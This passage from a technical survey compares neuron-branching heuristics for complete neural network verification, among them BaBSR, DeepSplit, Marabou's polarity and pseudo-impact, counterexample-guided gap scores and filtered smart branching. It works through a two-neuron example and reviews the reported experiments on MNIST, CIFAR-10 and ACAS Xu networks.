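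The main competitor was MIPplanet, which encodes the property as an integer program and solves it with the commercial solver Gurobi. Bunel and colleagues gave MIPplanet the same pre-activation bounds as BaBSR to make the comparison fair. They also ran Planet, Reluplex, ERAN and Neurify. ERAN combines bound propagation with integer programming, and Neurify splits neurons according to a gradient score.

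A first round eliminated most of the methods. It used only properties that MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds, and gave the other methods the same time limit. Planet, Reluplex and Neurify timed out on every property, as did reluBaB, which computes every pre-activation bound by linear programming and splits the first unstable neuron it finds. BaBSB, which splits inputs, settled some of the properties but did much worse than MIPplanet. It needs 1,568 bounds for each decision when there are 784 inputs. ERAN did about as well as MIPplanet, and BaBSR did better.

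Those three methods then ran on all the properties. On the smaller network, BaBSR did much better than MIPplanet on the easy properties, but its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest. ERAN did worse than both. On the larger network, BaBSR did much better than MIPplanet throughout, and ERAN also beat MIPplanet. BaBSR's advantage there was especially large on false properties.

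These results show that the complete verifier worked well, but they are weaker evidence about the score. Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's advantage over Planet and Reluplex to its choice of neurons and its ability to stop early. But the tools also computed bounds differently, and Planet and Reluplex used a different, possibly slower, linear-programming solver. BaBSR differed from reluBaB in both its branching rule and its method for computing pre-activation bounds. None of these MNIST comparisons changed only BaBSR's score, for example by replacing it with a random choice.

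The networks may also have suited the method. The larger one was trained with Wong and Kolter's procedure, which adjusts a network's weights to improve the same kind of bound that BaBSR uses for its estimates. Wong and Kolter report that their bounds are by far the tightest on networks trained this way. The MNIST results do not show how well the score would work on networks trained only for accuracy.

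### Long searches and correlated neurons

Bunel and colleagues suspected that BaBSR declined on hard properties because, after enough splits, its score's rough estimates no longer reflect the improvements still available. On the larger network, where at most a tenth as many splits fit within the time limit, BaBSR kept its lead at every level of difficulty, which gave this explanation some support. A similar decline appeared on 27 small problems built from a compressed version of MNIST, where BaBSR was best on easy properties but fell behind MIPplanet on difficult ones.

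The explanation is plausible, since BaBSR tends to split the neurons with the largest terms first. As those terms disappear, the effects that the score leaves out may account for more of the remaining gains. But Bunel and colleagues did not compare estimated and actual gains at different depths of the tree. Gurobi also has other techniques for hard integer programs, including extra constraints that tighten the relaxation, so MIPplanet might have caught up even if BaBSR's choices had stayed as good.

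The second failure, on TwinStream, has a clearer cause. Bunel and colleagues created this set of 81 artificial problems, in which each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network. The final layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The result is always that constant, so the property is true, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately cannot account for the two copies cancelling.

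MIPplanet did best on these problems. BaBSR and reluBaB did worse than the other verifiers that split neurons, but better than the two that split inputs. The main problem for reluBaB was the time it spent on linear programs, and for BaBSR it was the assumption that everything outside the split neuron stays the same.

Suppose two neurons in a layer always receive the same input. Fixing one as inactive makes the other inactive too, so a verifier that recomputes their bounds can remove two triangles with one split. The score includes only the first triangle. A third neuron with a slightly larger triangle and no duplicate would score higher, even though splitting it would remove less error. Partially correlated neurons show a weaker form of this effect, because fixing one narrows the bounds of the others without determining their states.

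A variant called BaBSRL did better on TwinStream than either BaBSR or reluBaB. It uses the same score as BaBSR, but after each split it recomputes the bounds of one layer by linear programming. Bunel and colleagues conclude that the tighter bounds improved the later scores. They suggest BaBSRL for large networks with highly correlated layers, though they did not test it on any. They caution that TwinStream may not represent real networks, since its weights are random rather than trained.

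### Use in current verifiers

BaBSR is still a competitive heuristic on its own. Davis and colleagues compared it with pseudo-impact, the best heuristic already in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Pseudo-impact estimates how much each neuron affects the total violation of the ReLU constraints in Marabou's tentative solution. With 30 minutes per property, Marabou solved 1,192 of 2,355 properties using BaBSR and 1,174 using pseudo-impact. BaBSR solved more properties on MNIST networks with 20 layers of 20 neurons (183 of 500, compared with 130), but fewer on those with two layers of 256 neurons (370, compared with 405).

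According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), α-β-CROWN's default heuristic uses BaBSR to propose a few neurons, then computes bounds to choose among them. This is a form of filtered smart branching, which De Palma and colleagues introduced with a modified version of the BaBSR score.

The approach also extends to relational verification, which compares a network's outputs on two inputs, for example to prove that similar inputs always give similar outputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, derived a corresponding score for splitting on the sign of the difference between a neuron's input values for the two network inputs. Their verifier solved 67 ACAS Xu problems with this score and 44 with random choice.

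## Scores from gradients, relaxation error and counterexamples

BaBSR estimates the gain from splitting a neuron using the neuron's influence on the lower bound, the height of its triangle and its bias. Several other scores need about as little computation, because they also reuse numbers from the bounding step without bounding any child subproblem. They differ mainly in whether they measure relaxation error by the width of the neuron's interval, by following the error into later layers, or only at the input where the relaxed network reaches its minimum. Most of them have no separate bias term, so the change of input scale that distorted BaBSR's scores in the example network would not affect them.

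### Gradient times width

The gradient of f with respect to a neuron's output is the rate at which f changes when that output changes. A neuron with a large gradient and a wide interval can move f a long way, which suggests a simple score:

|gradient| × (u − l).

Neurify, an early verifier that splits hidden neurons, ranks them by gradient information. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts it with ReluVal, which halves input ranges instead.

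In the example network, both gradients are −1 and both intervals have width 4, so A and B both score 4. A verifier that broke the tie in favor of B would need five subproblems instead of three. The tie arises because width is only a rough measure of relaxation error. Equally wide intervals can have triangles of very different heights.

The gradient also depends on where the verifier measures it. In the real network, inactive neurons block the gradient, so at a given input a neuron has zero gradient if every path from it to the output passes through an inactive neuron. A coefficient from the relaxed network, such as BaBSR's λ, shrinks at each unstable neuron but does not become zero there.

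Lu and Kumar compared Neurify with BaBSR on an MNIST network from the study by Bunel and colleagues. They used the 200 properties that BaBSR had solved fastest, each within a minute. Neurify had one processor core and two minutes for each property, and it timed out on 183 of the 200.

This result is weak evidence about gradient scores. Lu and Kumar selected properties that were easy for BaBSR, so the sample excluded any that were easy only for Neurify. The two tools also compute bounds differently. BaBSR solves a linear program containing every triangle, while Neurify passes linear functions forward through the network. *DEEPSPLIT* points out that Neurify also splits neurons layer by layer, starting with the first. That order limits which neurons the score can choose. To isolate the effect of a score, researchers have to change only its formula within the same verifier.

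### Following the error into later layers

Henriksen and Lomuscio distinguish three effects of a split. The direct effect is the removal of the neuron's own relaxation error. The indirect effect is that neurons in later layers get narrower intervals and therefore smaller triangle relaxations. The propagation effect comes from the change in slope, since the split neuron outputs either its exact input or zero. Their verifier, DeepSplit, scores each neuron by the direct and indirect effects together.

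DeepSplit gets the numbers it needs from a forward pass that propagates a linear function of the inputs and a list of errors. At each unstable ReLU, the pass continues with the lower line and adds a new error equal to the largest distance between the upper and lower lines. Later weights and slopes scale this error, so the pass also gives e(n, m), the amount of error from neuron n that reaches a later neuron m. This amount raises m's upper bound if it is positive and lowers m's lower bound if it is negative.

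At the output, only negative errors pull down the lower bound on f. For a single property f(x) ≥ 0, the direct score is therefore

d(n) = max(0, −e(n, f)).

If the lower and upper lines are parallel, as in Wong and Kolter's bound, d(n) equals BaBSR's backup score, which is λ times the height of the triangle. In the example network, this value is 1 for A and 0.9375 for B.

The indirect score estimates what fraction of a later neuron's error the split would remove. If the upper bound of neuron m fell to 0, m would be inactive and its error would disappear. Henriksen and Lomuscio assume that the error shrinks in proportion as the bound moves toward 0:

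r(n, m) = e(n, m)/u if e(n, m) is positive, and e(n, m)/l if it is negative,

where l and u are the bounds of m. The full score is

s(n) = d(n) + Σ r(n, m) s(m),

with the sum running over all neurons m in later hidden layers. The verifier starts with the last hidden layer, where the sum is empty, and works backwards.

Suppose a later neuron has bounds [−2, 4] and a score of 3, and neuron n contributes an error of 1 to that upper bound. The fraction is 1/4, so n receives an extra 0.75. However, lowering the upper bound from 4 to 3 reduces the height of the triangle by only 10%, from 1.33 to 1.2. The height falls slowly at first and faster as the bound approaches 0, so the proportional rule always overstates the effect of moving one bound part of the way to 0.

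Henriksen and Lomuscio leave out the propagation effect because it had little impact in their experiments, but it can be large for a single child. In the example network, it cancels 0.75 of A's direct score of 1 when A is fixed active, and all of B's direct score of 0.9375 when B is fixed active.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect score by switching off parts of DeepSplit one at a time on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

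| Version of DeepSplit | Properties solved | Time (seconds) | Mean branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Direct score only | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| Looser encoding of splits | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |
| No backward bound propagation | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |

Without the indirect score, the tree was about 20 times larger and the run took nearly 14 times as long. Only the score changed, so this is much better evidence than the Neurify comparison. But it covers only one shallow network, and the baseline was the direct score alone rather than BaBSR. Removing the backward pass hurt performance even more, so on this network the quality of the bounds mattered more than the choice of score.

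DeepSplit's main drawback is that it needs a second bounding method. It runs a backward pass similar to CROWN's for tight bounds and a forward pass for the errors. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) mention this drawback in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. A verifier that already tracks forward errors can compute the score with almost no extra work, but CROWN-based verifiers would have to add the forward pass.

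DeepSplit's indirect score covers only later layers, so it misses cases like TwinStream, where fixing one neuron settles its duplicate in the same layer. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) addresses dependencies more directly. According to Ferrari and colleagues, its rule splits the neuron on which the most other ReLUs depend, to leave as few unstable neurons as possible. This counts the neurons a split would settle, but the count alone does not measure how much each contributes to the error in f.

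### Balance and past impact in Marabou

Marabou has two scores that do not need a backward pass. The first, polarity, favors neurons whose intervals are balanced around zero. The balance of an interval is

p = (u + l)/(u − l),

which is 0 when zero lies in the middle and approaches 1 or −1 when zero lies near one end. Neuron A has p = 0 and B has p = 0.25, so polarity selects A.

The triangle's height is (u − l)(1 − p²)/4, where p is the polarity, so ranking neurons by balance is the same as ranking them by height divided by width. This takes only a few arithmetic operations per neuron, but it doesn't measure the size of the error or its effect on f. A neuron with bounds of [−0.01, 0.01] would rank above B even though its triangle is less than a hundredth as high.

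The second score, pseudo-impact, uses information from the search. Marabou's linear program assigns each neuron a tentative input z and output y, which may not satisfy y = ReLU(z). The excess is y − ReLU(z), and the sum of infeasibilities is the total excess over all neurons. If this sum reaches 0, every neuron satisfies y = ReLU(z) and the tentative solution is a real counterexample. At the relaxed minimum of the example network, A has an excess of 1 and B has none.

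Pseudo-impact estimates each neuron's effect on this sum and updates the estimate from the changes Marabou observes. It works much like pseudocosts in integer programming and, like them, is less reliable at the top of the tree, where there is little history to use. Marabou therefore uses a different rule for the first few splits. Swisa and Katz found that rule efficient on networks with few inputs, so they used it for the first three splits under every heuristic they compared.

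The comparison ran inside Marabou on ACAS Xu networks, with a one-hour limit per property. One set of properties contained the standard safety properties, and the other required the network's advice to stay the same near a given input. The average times count each timeout as an hour.

| | Polarity | BaBSR | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: timeouts out of 170 | 27 | 25 | 63 |
| Safety: mean time (seconds) | 771 | 776 | 1,347 |
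| Robustness: timeouts out of 2,970 | 144 | 176 | 563 |
| Robustness: mean time (seconds) | 349 | 377 | 750 |

Polarity did about as well as BaBSR on the safety properties and slightly better on robustness, despite using only two numbers per neuron. Pseudo-impact did much worse, particularly on false properties. On the robustness set it proved 90% as many true properties as polarity but found only 35% as many counterexamples.

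Davis and colleagues found instead that pseudo-impact solved nearly as many properties as BaBSR and beat it on wide MNIST networks. Both comparisons used Marabou, so the disagreement suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the network and the type of property. Polarity's good results on the small ACAS Xu networks may not carry over to image classifiers, where thousands of neurons differ much more in their influence on f.

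### Constraints that cover several neurons

A triangle relaxation treats every neuron separately, even when two neurons cannot both have large outputs. A multi-neuron constraint is a linear inequality that covers the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in the same layer. In the example network, the outputs of A and B never add up to more than 2.5, so a verifier could add the constraint

y(A) + y(B) ≤ 2.5.

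Since f is 3.3 minus these two outputs, the lower bound rises from −0.2 to 0.8 and the proof needs no split at all.

Ferrari and colleagues built a verifier called MN-BaB around such constraints. It gives each constraint k a multiplier γ(k), which is never negative, and adjusts the multipliers to raise the lower bound. A positive multiplier after this adjustment means that the constraint is active, so it is holding the bound up. MN-BaB uses the same multipliers to choose splits. If P(k, j) and Q(k, j) are the coefficients of neuron j's output and input in constraint k, the active constraint score is

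s(j) = |Σ γ(k)P(k, j)| + |Σ γ(k)Q(k, j)|,

where both sums run over the constraints in the neuron's layer. A neuron scores highly if its input or output has large coefficients in constraints that strongly affect the bound. Splitting it makes its encoding exact, which tightens all of those constraints. With the constraint above and a multiplier of 1, A and B would both score 1.

Calculating the score takes only a weighted sum, with no additional backward pass. Adding the constraints takes longer. On the residual network ResNet6-A, it raised the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds per image before any splitting, and increased the share of images verified from 30% to 39%.

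Ferrari and colleagues then compared branching rules with the constraints enabled throughout. They used the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two networks with the same architecture. One of them, ResNet6-B, was trained with stronger regularization, which usually makes a network easier to verify.

| Branching rule | ResNet6-A: verified | ResNet6-A: mean time | ResNet6-B: verified | ResNet6-B: mean time |
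|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 47% | 212.8 s | 63% | 65.5 s |
| Filtered smart branching | 45% | 239.7 s | 64% | 67.0 s |
| Active constraint score | 51% | 186.4 s | 65% | 52.0 s |

Compared with BaBSR, the active constraint score reduced tree size more than average time, because both rules timed out on many of the same properties. Ferrari and colleagues counted how many subproblems each rule needed to reach the same lower bound. The active constraint score needed fewer on 75% of the ResNet6-A properties that required splitting and on all such ResNet6-B properties, with reductions of one to two orders of magnitude.

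BaBSR still did better on several smaller networks. When both rules also accounted for the computation each split requires, BaBSR verified 78.3% of images on an MNIST network called ConvBig in an average of 20.8 seconds, while the active constraint score verified 77.2% in 46.2 seconds. On the larger CIFAR-10 version of ConvBig, the active constraint score verified more images, 51.5% compared with 49.4% for BaBSR. Ferrari and colleagues explain that larger networks have more active constraints, which makes the score more informative. BaBSR estimates gains under single-neuron relaxations, so its estimates may not match the bounds MN-BaB computes.

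### The error at a spurious counterexample

BaBSR and DeepSplit measure a neuron's largest possible error, but the relaxed network may reach its minimum at an input where that neuron has hardly any error. For example, neuron B's triangle is nearly as high as A's, but B contributes nothing to the root bound of −0.2.

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) base a score on the input where the bound fails. Bound propagation ends with a linear function of the network's inputs, and the signs of its coefficients give the point where it is lowest. If f is not negative there, the point is a spurious counterexample, which violates the property only in the relaxed network. In the example network, this point is the corner (1, −1), where the bound is −0.2 and f is 0.8.

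Let z* be a neuron's input at the spurious counterexample. The directional relaxation gap score is

s = max(λ, 0) × [(u/(u−l))(z* − l) − ReLU(z*)].

The expression in square brackets is the distance from the ReLU up to the upper line at z*. BaBSR's backup score has the same form but uses the largest such distance, which occurs at z = 0. Here λ comes from the verifier's own backward pass, so it depends on the lower lines the verifier uses.

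| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times width | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSplit's direct score | 1 | 0.9375 |
| Directional relaxation gap | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller true gain | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the directional relaxation gap separates the two neurons clearly, because all of the error at the corner comes from A.

At the root of the search, the gaps account for all of the relaxation error at the spurious counterexample. Each time the backward pass replaces a ReLU with a line, the value at that input falls by the neuron's gap times the size of its coefficient, and every other step is exact. The sum of these drops is therefore the difference between f and the lower bound at that input, provided that the gap for neurons with negative λ is measured to the lower line. In the example, the sum is 1 + 0, which equals 0.8 − (−0.2).

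This accounting covers only one input. After a split removes the largest gap, the minimum can move to a different input where other neurons have large gaps. Splitting A therefore gains only 0.25 in its active child, even though A was responsible for an error of 1.

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage over width with two neurons that have equal influence on f. One has bounds [−2, 18] and an input of 8 at the spurious counterexample, and the other has bounds [−4, 4] and an input of 0. A width-based score prefers the first neuron, but the second has the larger gap, 2 compared with 1. BaBSR's backup score would also choose the second neuron, since the triangles have heights of 1.8 and 2.

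The formula leaves out gaps to the lower line because α-CROWN can reduce the error there by adjusting the line's slope. The upper line is fixed once l and u are known, so Li and colleagues reserve splits for errors that slope adjustment cannot reduce. They compared this formula with a symmetric version that counts both kinds of gap. On properties that both versions solved, leaving out the lower gaps cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on a CIFAR-10 network called Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide, and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The symmetric version needed fewer branches on only one property across the three networks.

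### How the counterexample score compares with BaBSR

Li and colleagues also tested the score inside α-β-CROWN, with BaBSR as the main baseline.

| Network | BaBSR: mean (median) branches | Gap score: mean (median) branches | BaBSR: mean time | Gap score: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 9.80 s | 7.07 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 25.18 s | 30.90 s |
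| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 40.66 s | 29.37 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 8.53 s | 9.64 s |

A few very long searches dominate the averages. On Deep, the mean fell by more than 99%, but at least half the properties needed no more than one branch under either rule. On Wide, the new score did at least as well as BaBSR on 83% of properties, but its mean was larger because it did badly on a handful of hard ones. It also timed out on 4% of the Wide properties, and BaBSR on 3%. The results favor the new score on Deep and Base, but they do not show that it reliably makes trees smaller.

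The ConvBig results show that the score adds a little computation time, although Li and colleagues say it needs no extra computation because the bounding step already produces the coefficients and the linear function. Most properties there needed no splitting, and the new score matched or beat BaBSR's time on only 44% of them. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time to constructing the spurious counterexample and calculating the gaps.

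A further experiment changed one ingredient of the score at a time.

| Version of the score | Deep: mean branches | Deep: mean time | Wide: mean branches | Wide: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 7.1 s | 52,884 | 30.9 s |
| Gap at the center of the region | 11 | 7.5 s | 79,847 | 45.1 s |
| Height of the triangle | 11,385 | 14.9 s | 96,097 | 55.2 s |
| Gradient of the real network | 310,939 | 212.1 s | 695,209 | 398.0 s |

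Unlike the Neurify comparison, the last row reports a controlled test of gradient information. Replacing the relaxation's coefficients with gradients of the real network at the spurious counterexample made the trees far larger on both networks. Li and colleagues suggest that the gradients vanish or become noisy as they pass back through the layers. The test shows that using the spurious counterexample is not enough if influence is measured on the real network instead of the relaxation. It does not rule out every gradient score, since a verifier could compute gradients over the whole region instead of at one input.

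The choice of input mattered less. Measuring the gap at the center of the region worked almost as well on Deep, but it took about 50% more branches on Wide. Using the height of the triangle, which is close to BaBSR's backup score, gave larger average trees on both.

### Choosing neurons to encode exactly

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, use a related score to choose which neurons to encode exactly. Their verifier writes a partial integer program, in which these few neurons each have an on-or-off variable and the rest keep their triangle relaxations. The solver Gurobi then finds the bound by branching on those variables. Its worst-case running time doubles with each exact neuron, so the verifier needs a small set that tightens the bound as much as possible.

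Liao and colleagues distinguish global scores from solution-aware scores. A global score, such as BaBSR's, depends only on the bounds and weights, so it stays the same wherever the relaxed network reaches its minimum. Solution-aware scoring first solves one linear program with every neuron relaxed. It then estimates how much f would rise if a neuron's output in that solution moved to its correct value.

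The calculation is simple for a neuron in the last hidden layer. If the solution gives it the input z* and output y*, and its weight in f is w, its score is

s = −w(y* − ReLU(z*)).

This score is 1 for A and 0 for B, the same as the directional relaxation gap. When w is positive, the linear program lowers the output to the ReLU's exact value, so the score is 0.

For a neuron one layer earlier, the verifier follows the correction through the next layer. Correcting the neuron's output changes the input of each next-layer neuron by some amount Δ. The resulting change in that neuron's output depends on its position in the solution:

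- If its weight in f is negative, it lies on its upper line, and its output changes by (u/(u−l))Δ.
- If its weight is positive and its input z* is at least 0, its output changes by Δ, but cannot fall below 0.
- If its weight is positive and z* is negative, its output stays at 0 unless Δ is large enough to make the input positive, in which case it rises to z* + Δ.

The score is the sum of these output changes, each multiplied by the neuron's weight in f.

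A global score does not depend on whether a later neuron is on or off at the current input. For example, suppose an early neuron has bounds [−1, 1], an input of 0 and a relaxed output of 0.5, so the correction is −0.5. It feeds a later neuron with weight −1, so the correction raises that neuron's input by 0.5. The later neuron has bounds [−2, 2] and weight 1 in f. If its input was 1 before the correction, its output rises by 0.5 and the early neuron scores 0.5. If its input was −1, it stays off and the early neuron scores 0. BaBSR's λ uses a slope of one half at the later neuron in both cases, so the score is 0.25.

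Liao and colleagues proved that the solution-aware score is never smaller than the true improvement from encoding the neuron exactly. A score of 0 therefore guarantees that the neuron can keep its triangle without weakening the bound. The global scores don't guarantee this because they can be too low, as in the case where the true value is 0.5. The solution-aware score can still be too high, since the solver may find a different minimum after the correction. In the example network, A scores 1, but encoding it exactly raises the bound by only 0.25.

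The experiments used CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs. For one image, Liao and colleagues measured how narrow the intervals in the fourth layer became as they encoded more neurons exactly. With 10 exact neurons, solution-aware scoring matched what a global score adapted from filtered smart branching achieved with 22. With 4, it matched the result of 24 chosen by an older rule, which multiplies the size of a neuron's weight by the width of its interval. The older rule is a form of gradient times width, but some of its disadvantage arises because it is limited to the layer just before the target.

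Running time differed less than the number of neurons did. Liao and colleagues found that many neurons chosen by the global score had no effect on the bound and added little to Gurobi's running time. Solution-aware scoring was still faster at every level of accuracy they tested.

Their complete verifier runs α-β-CROWN briefly, then uses partial integer programs on whatever remains. On CNN-B-Adv it left 11% of images undecided, compared with 20% for α-β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Average times were similar, at 417 and 373 seconds. As with Neurify, this compares whole tools, and the new verifier also computes much tighter bounds for hidden neurons. An older version of α-β-CROWN that also tightens these bounds, using full integer programs, matched it on the smallest MNIST network, with 13% undecided.

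A score can select a good set of neurons but give a poor order for splitting them. Liao and colleagues used solution-aware scoring to select the exact neurons, then gave Gurobi different fixed orders for branching on them. With 50 exact neurons, the global order took 253 seconds and the solution-aware order took 759, and both reached the same bound. With 60, the global order took 281 seconds and Gurobi's own adaptive order took 306. The solution-aware order took 971 seconds and ended with a weaker bound.

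Liao and colleagues explain that the solution-aware order is accurate for only one branch of the tree, because it is based on the minimum at the root, which moves as soon as the solver starts splitting. A global order is less precise at the root but remains reasonable across many branches. The directional relaxation gap avoids the problem by finding a new spurious counterexample for every subproblem. This is practical because it only requires checking signs, while solution-aware scoring would require solving a new linear program each time.

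## Shortlisting neurons and computing their bounds: filtered smart branching

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses a fast score to cut thousands of unstable neurons down to a handful, then computes lower bounds for both children of each remaining neuron. It is a compromise between BaBSR, which doesn't compute bounds for any children, and strong branching, which computes them for the children of every unstable neuron.

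De Palma and colleagues designed FSB for BaDNB, a verifier that runs on a GPU. BaDNB bounds each subproblem with an iterative method that passes through the network many times, so using a few more passes to choose the split adds little to the total time.

### The procedure

For each subproblem, FSB chooses a neuron as follows:

1. Run BaBSR's backward pass once to find λ for every neuron. Use it to compute two scores for each unstable neuron: a modified version of BaBSR's main score, and BaBSR's backup score, which is λ times the height of the triangle.
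2. In each layer of ReLUs, shortlist the neuron with the highest main score and the neuron with the highest backup score.
3. For each shortlisted neuron, compute a lower bound for the active child and another for the inactive child. Compute each bound with both CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, and keep the higher result.
4. Take the lower of the neuron's two child bounds. Split the neuron for which this value is highest.

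BaBSR uses the backup score only when every main score is close to zero, whereas FSB uses it at every split. FSB compares scores only within a layer and chooses between layers using computed bounds, so it has no rule like BaBSR's for holding back large convolution layers.

Step 3 works with any fast bounding method. *E-Globe* (2026), for example, describes FSB with an iterative dual bound instead of CROWN.

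### How many bounds a decision takes

A network with n linear layers has n − 1 layers of ReLUs. FSB therefore shortlists at most 2(n − 1) neurons and bounds at most 4(n − 1) children. Bounding each child with two methods takes up to 8(n − 1) backward passes, and computing the scores takes one more. The two scores sometimes select the same neuron, which reduces the count.

Lu and Kumar's smallest CIFAR-10 network, Base, has three ReLU layers, so FSB bounds at most 12 children per subproblem, compared with about 2,600 for strong branching in a typical one. Wider layers give strong branching more neurons to test but do not lengthen FSB's shortlist, which grows by at most two neurons with each added layer.

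The example network has only two neurons, so FSB saves nothing over strong branching, but it shows how the two stages interact.

| | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB's main score | 1 | 1.25 | B |
| Backup score | 1 | 0.9375 | A |
| Bound of the active child | 0.05 | −0.2 | |
| Bound of the inactive child | 0.8 | 1.3 | |
| Lower of the two bounds | 0.05 | −0.2 | A |

B enters the shortlist through the main score and A through the backup score. The two bounding methods give the same result here because they always use the upper line for both neurons. FSB splits A, the better choice, even though B has the higher main score.

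### What the modified score measures

FSB's main score is

s = | min(0, λb) − (u/(u−l))λb + (ul/(u−l)) max(λ, 0) |.

BaBSR's score, written in the same form, has max(0, λb) as its first term. De Palma and colleagues say they changed the maximum to a minimum to favor splits that improve both children instead of only one, but the algebra shows that the change has the opposite effect.

Let G be BaBSR's estimated gain for the inactive child:

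G = (u/(u−l))λb − (ul/(u−l)) max(λ, 0).

The estimated gain for the active child is G − λb. BaBSR's score is |max(0, λb) − G|, the size of the smaller gain, and FSB's score is |min(0, λb) − G|, the larger gain. Because G is subtracted, the minimum inside the formula selects the larger gain, whether λ is positive or negative. For B, BaBSR's score is 0.75 and FSB's is 1.25.

Ranking by the larger gain was the worst rule in Achterberg's tests on integer programs, but as a filter it has one advantage over BaBSR's score. A large bias cannot reduce the score of a neuron with a tall triangle to zero, as it can in BaBSR, because the larger estimate is never negative and, when λ is above 0, is never less than the backup score. The example network shows this difference with the shifted input ranges that misled BaBSR.

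| Input range | BaBSR: A | BaBSR: B | FSB: A | FSB: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 |
| x₁ from 4 to 6, x₂ from −1 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 3.5 | 2.625 |

A is the better split in every row, but BaBSR's score selects it only in the first row and FSB's only in the other two. Neither score is reliable when the bias is large.

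The mistaken explanation matters less because the score is used only to choose the shortlist. FSB's preference for balanced splits comes from step 4, which ranks each candidate by the bound of its worse child. A lopsided split can be shortlisted, but it cannot beat a candidate whose worse child has a higher bound. The filter does harm only when it leaves out a good neuron, because FSB then never computes that neuron's bounds. The backup score reduces this risk by giving each layer a second candidate, chosen without using the bias.

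Step 4 ignores the better child's bound, which can lead FSB to choose a worse split. Suppose the parent's bound is −0.2, the first candidate's child bounds are −0.1 and 0.5, and the second candidate's are both −0.08. FSB chooses the second, which leaves two subproblems open instead of one. Ranking by Lu and Kumar's relative improvement would select the first, which scores 0.75 against 0.6 for the second.

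### Tests with the bounding method held fixed

De Palma and colleagues compared FSB with three other rules on Base and on Lu and Kumar's two larger CIFAR-10 networks, Wide and Deep. They tested 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour per property. They ran every rule with the same bounding method, a GPU solver called Proximal that approximates the linear program's bound, and updated pre-activation bounds in the same way after each split.

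One of the rules, mSR, works like BaBSR but uses FSB's main score, with no shortlist. Another is Lu and Kumar's graph neural network (GNN), which is trained to imitate strong branching. De Palma and colleagues retrained it for the new bounding method but left out its fine-tuning during verification, which had made little difference in earlier tests.

| Network | Measure | BaBSR | mSR | GNN | FSB |
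|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Timeouts | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| | Mean subproblems | 146,700 | 125,989 | 92,904 | 85,434 |
| | Mean time | 823 s | 704 s | 634 s | 546 s |
| Wide | Timeouts | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| | Mean subproblems | 67,496 | 38,477 | 25,337 | 20,324 |
| | Mean time | 524 s | 300 s | 275 s | 247 s |
| Deep | Timeouts | 4% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| | Mean subproblems | 15,443 | 13,573 | 3,959 | 1,702 |
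| | Mean time | 234 s | 256 s | 88 s | 32 s |

FSB had the smallest trees and the shortest times on all three networks. Its trees were 42% smaller than BaBSR's on Base, 70% smaller on Wide and 89% smaller on Deep. It also did better than the GNN, though only slightly on Base, and it needs no training.

Changing the score alone (the mSR column) reduced tree size by 14% on Base, 43% on Wide and 12% on Deep, so ranking by the larger estimate helped on these networks. Their inputs are images, and biases may have distorted BaBSR's smaller estimate as in the example. On Deep, mSR was slower than BaBSR despite its smaller trees. De Palma and colleagues found that it tended to split neurons in earlier layers, so the verifier had to update the bounds of more layers after each split.

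Adding the shortlist and the bound check reduced tree size by a further 32% on Base, 47% on Wide and 87% on Deep. Under all four rules, choosing splits took negligible time compared with bounding subproblems.

The average times count each timeout as a full hour, so timeouts alone account for 432 of FSB's 546 seconds on Base. The average tree sizes include these unfinished searches, for which they count only the subproblems visited before the limit. The choice of properties may have put BaBSR at a disadvantage, because Lu and Kumar adjusted the size of each perturbation until the property was moderately hard for BaBSR. This excluded any property that was easy for BaBSR but hard for other rules.

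### Separating better splits from faster bounds

The paper's abstract reports that BaDNB reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50. This figure is for the whole verifier, not the branching heuristic alone. It is consistent with the comparison on Deep, where ERAN averaged 546 seconds and BaDNB 10.5, but ERAN ran on a CPU and used entirely different methods.

The experiments also let us follow the changes from BaBSR to BaDNB one at a time. Each row below adds a change to the row above it, and the numbers are mean times in seconds.

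| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs solved by Gurobi | 1,352 | 1,237 | 783 |
| Proximal instead of Gurobi | 809 | 499 | 207 |
| FSB instead of BaBSR's rule | 527 | 246 | 31 |
| CROWN for pre-activation bounds, at the root only | 329 | 230 | 11.4 |
| Number of bounding passes adjusted during the search | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |

FSB made the verifier 1.5 times as fast on Base, 2.0 times on Wide and 6.6 times on Deep. The other changes together made it a further 2.8, 3.7 and 11 times as fast. Faster bounding therefore gave a larger total speedup than FSB on every network, although FSB was the largest single improvement on Deep. The exact factors depend on the order in which the changes are added, since a better branching rule saves less time when each subproblem takes less time to bound.

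The fourth row shows how much accuracy a verifier can give up for speed. Recomputing the CROWN bounds after every split gave smaller trees on all three networks than computing them only at the root, with 56,824 subproblems on Base compared with 97,219, but it was slower overall.

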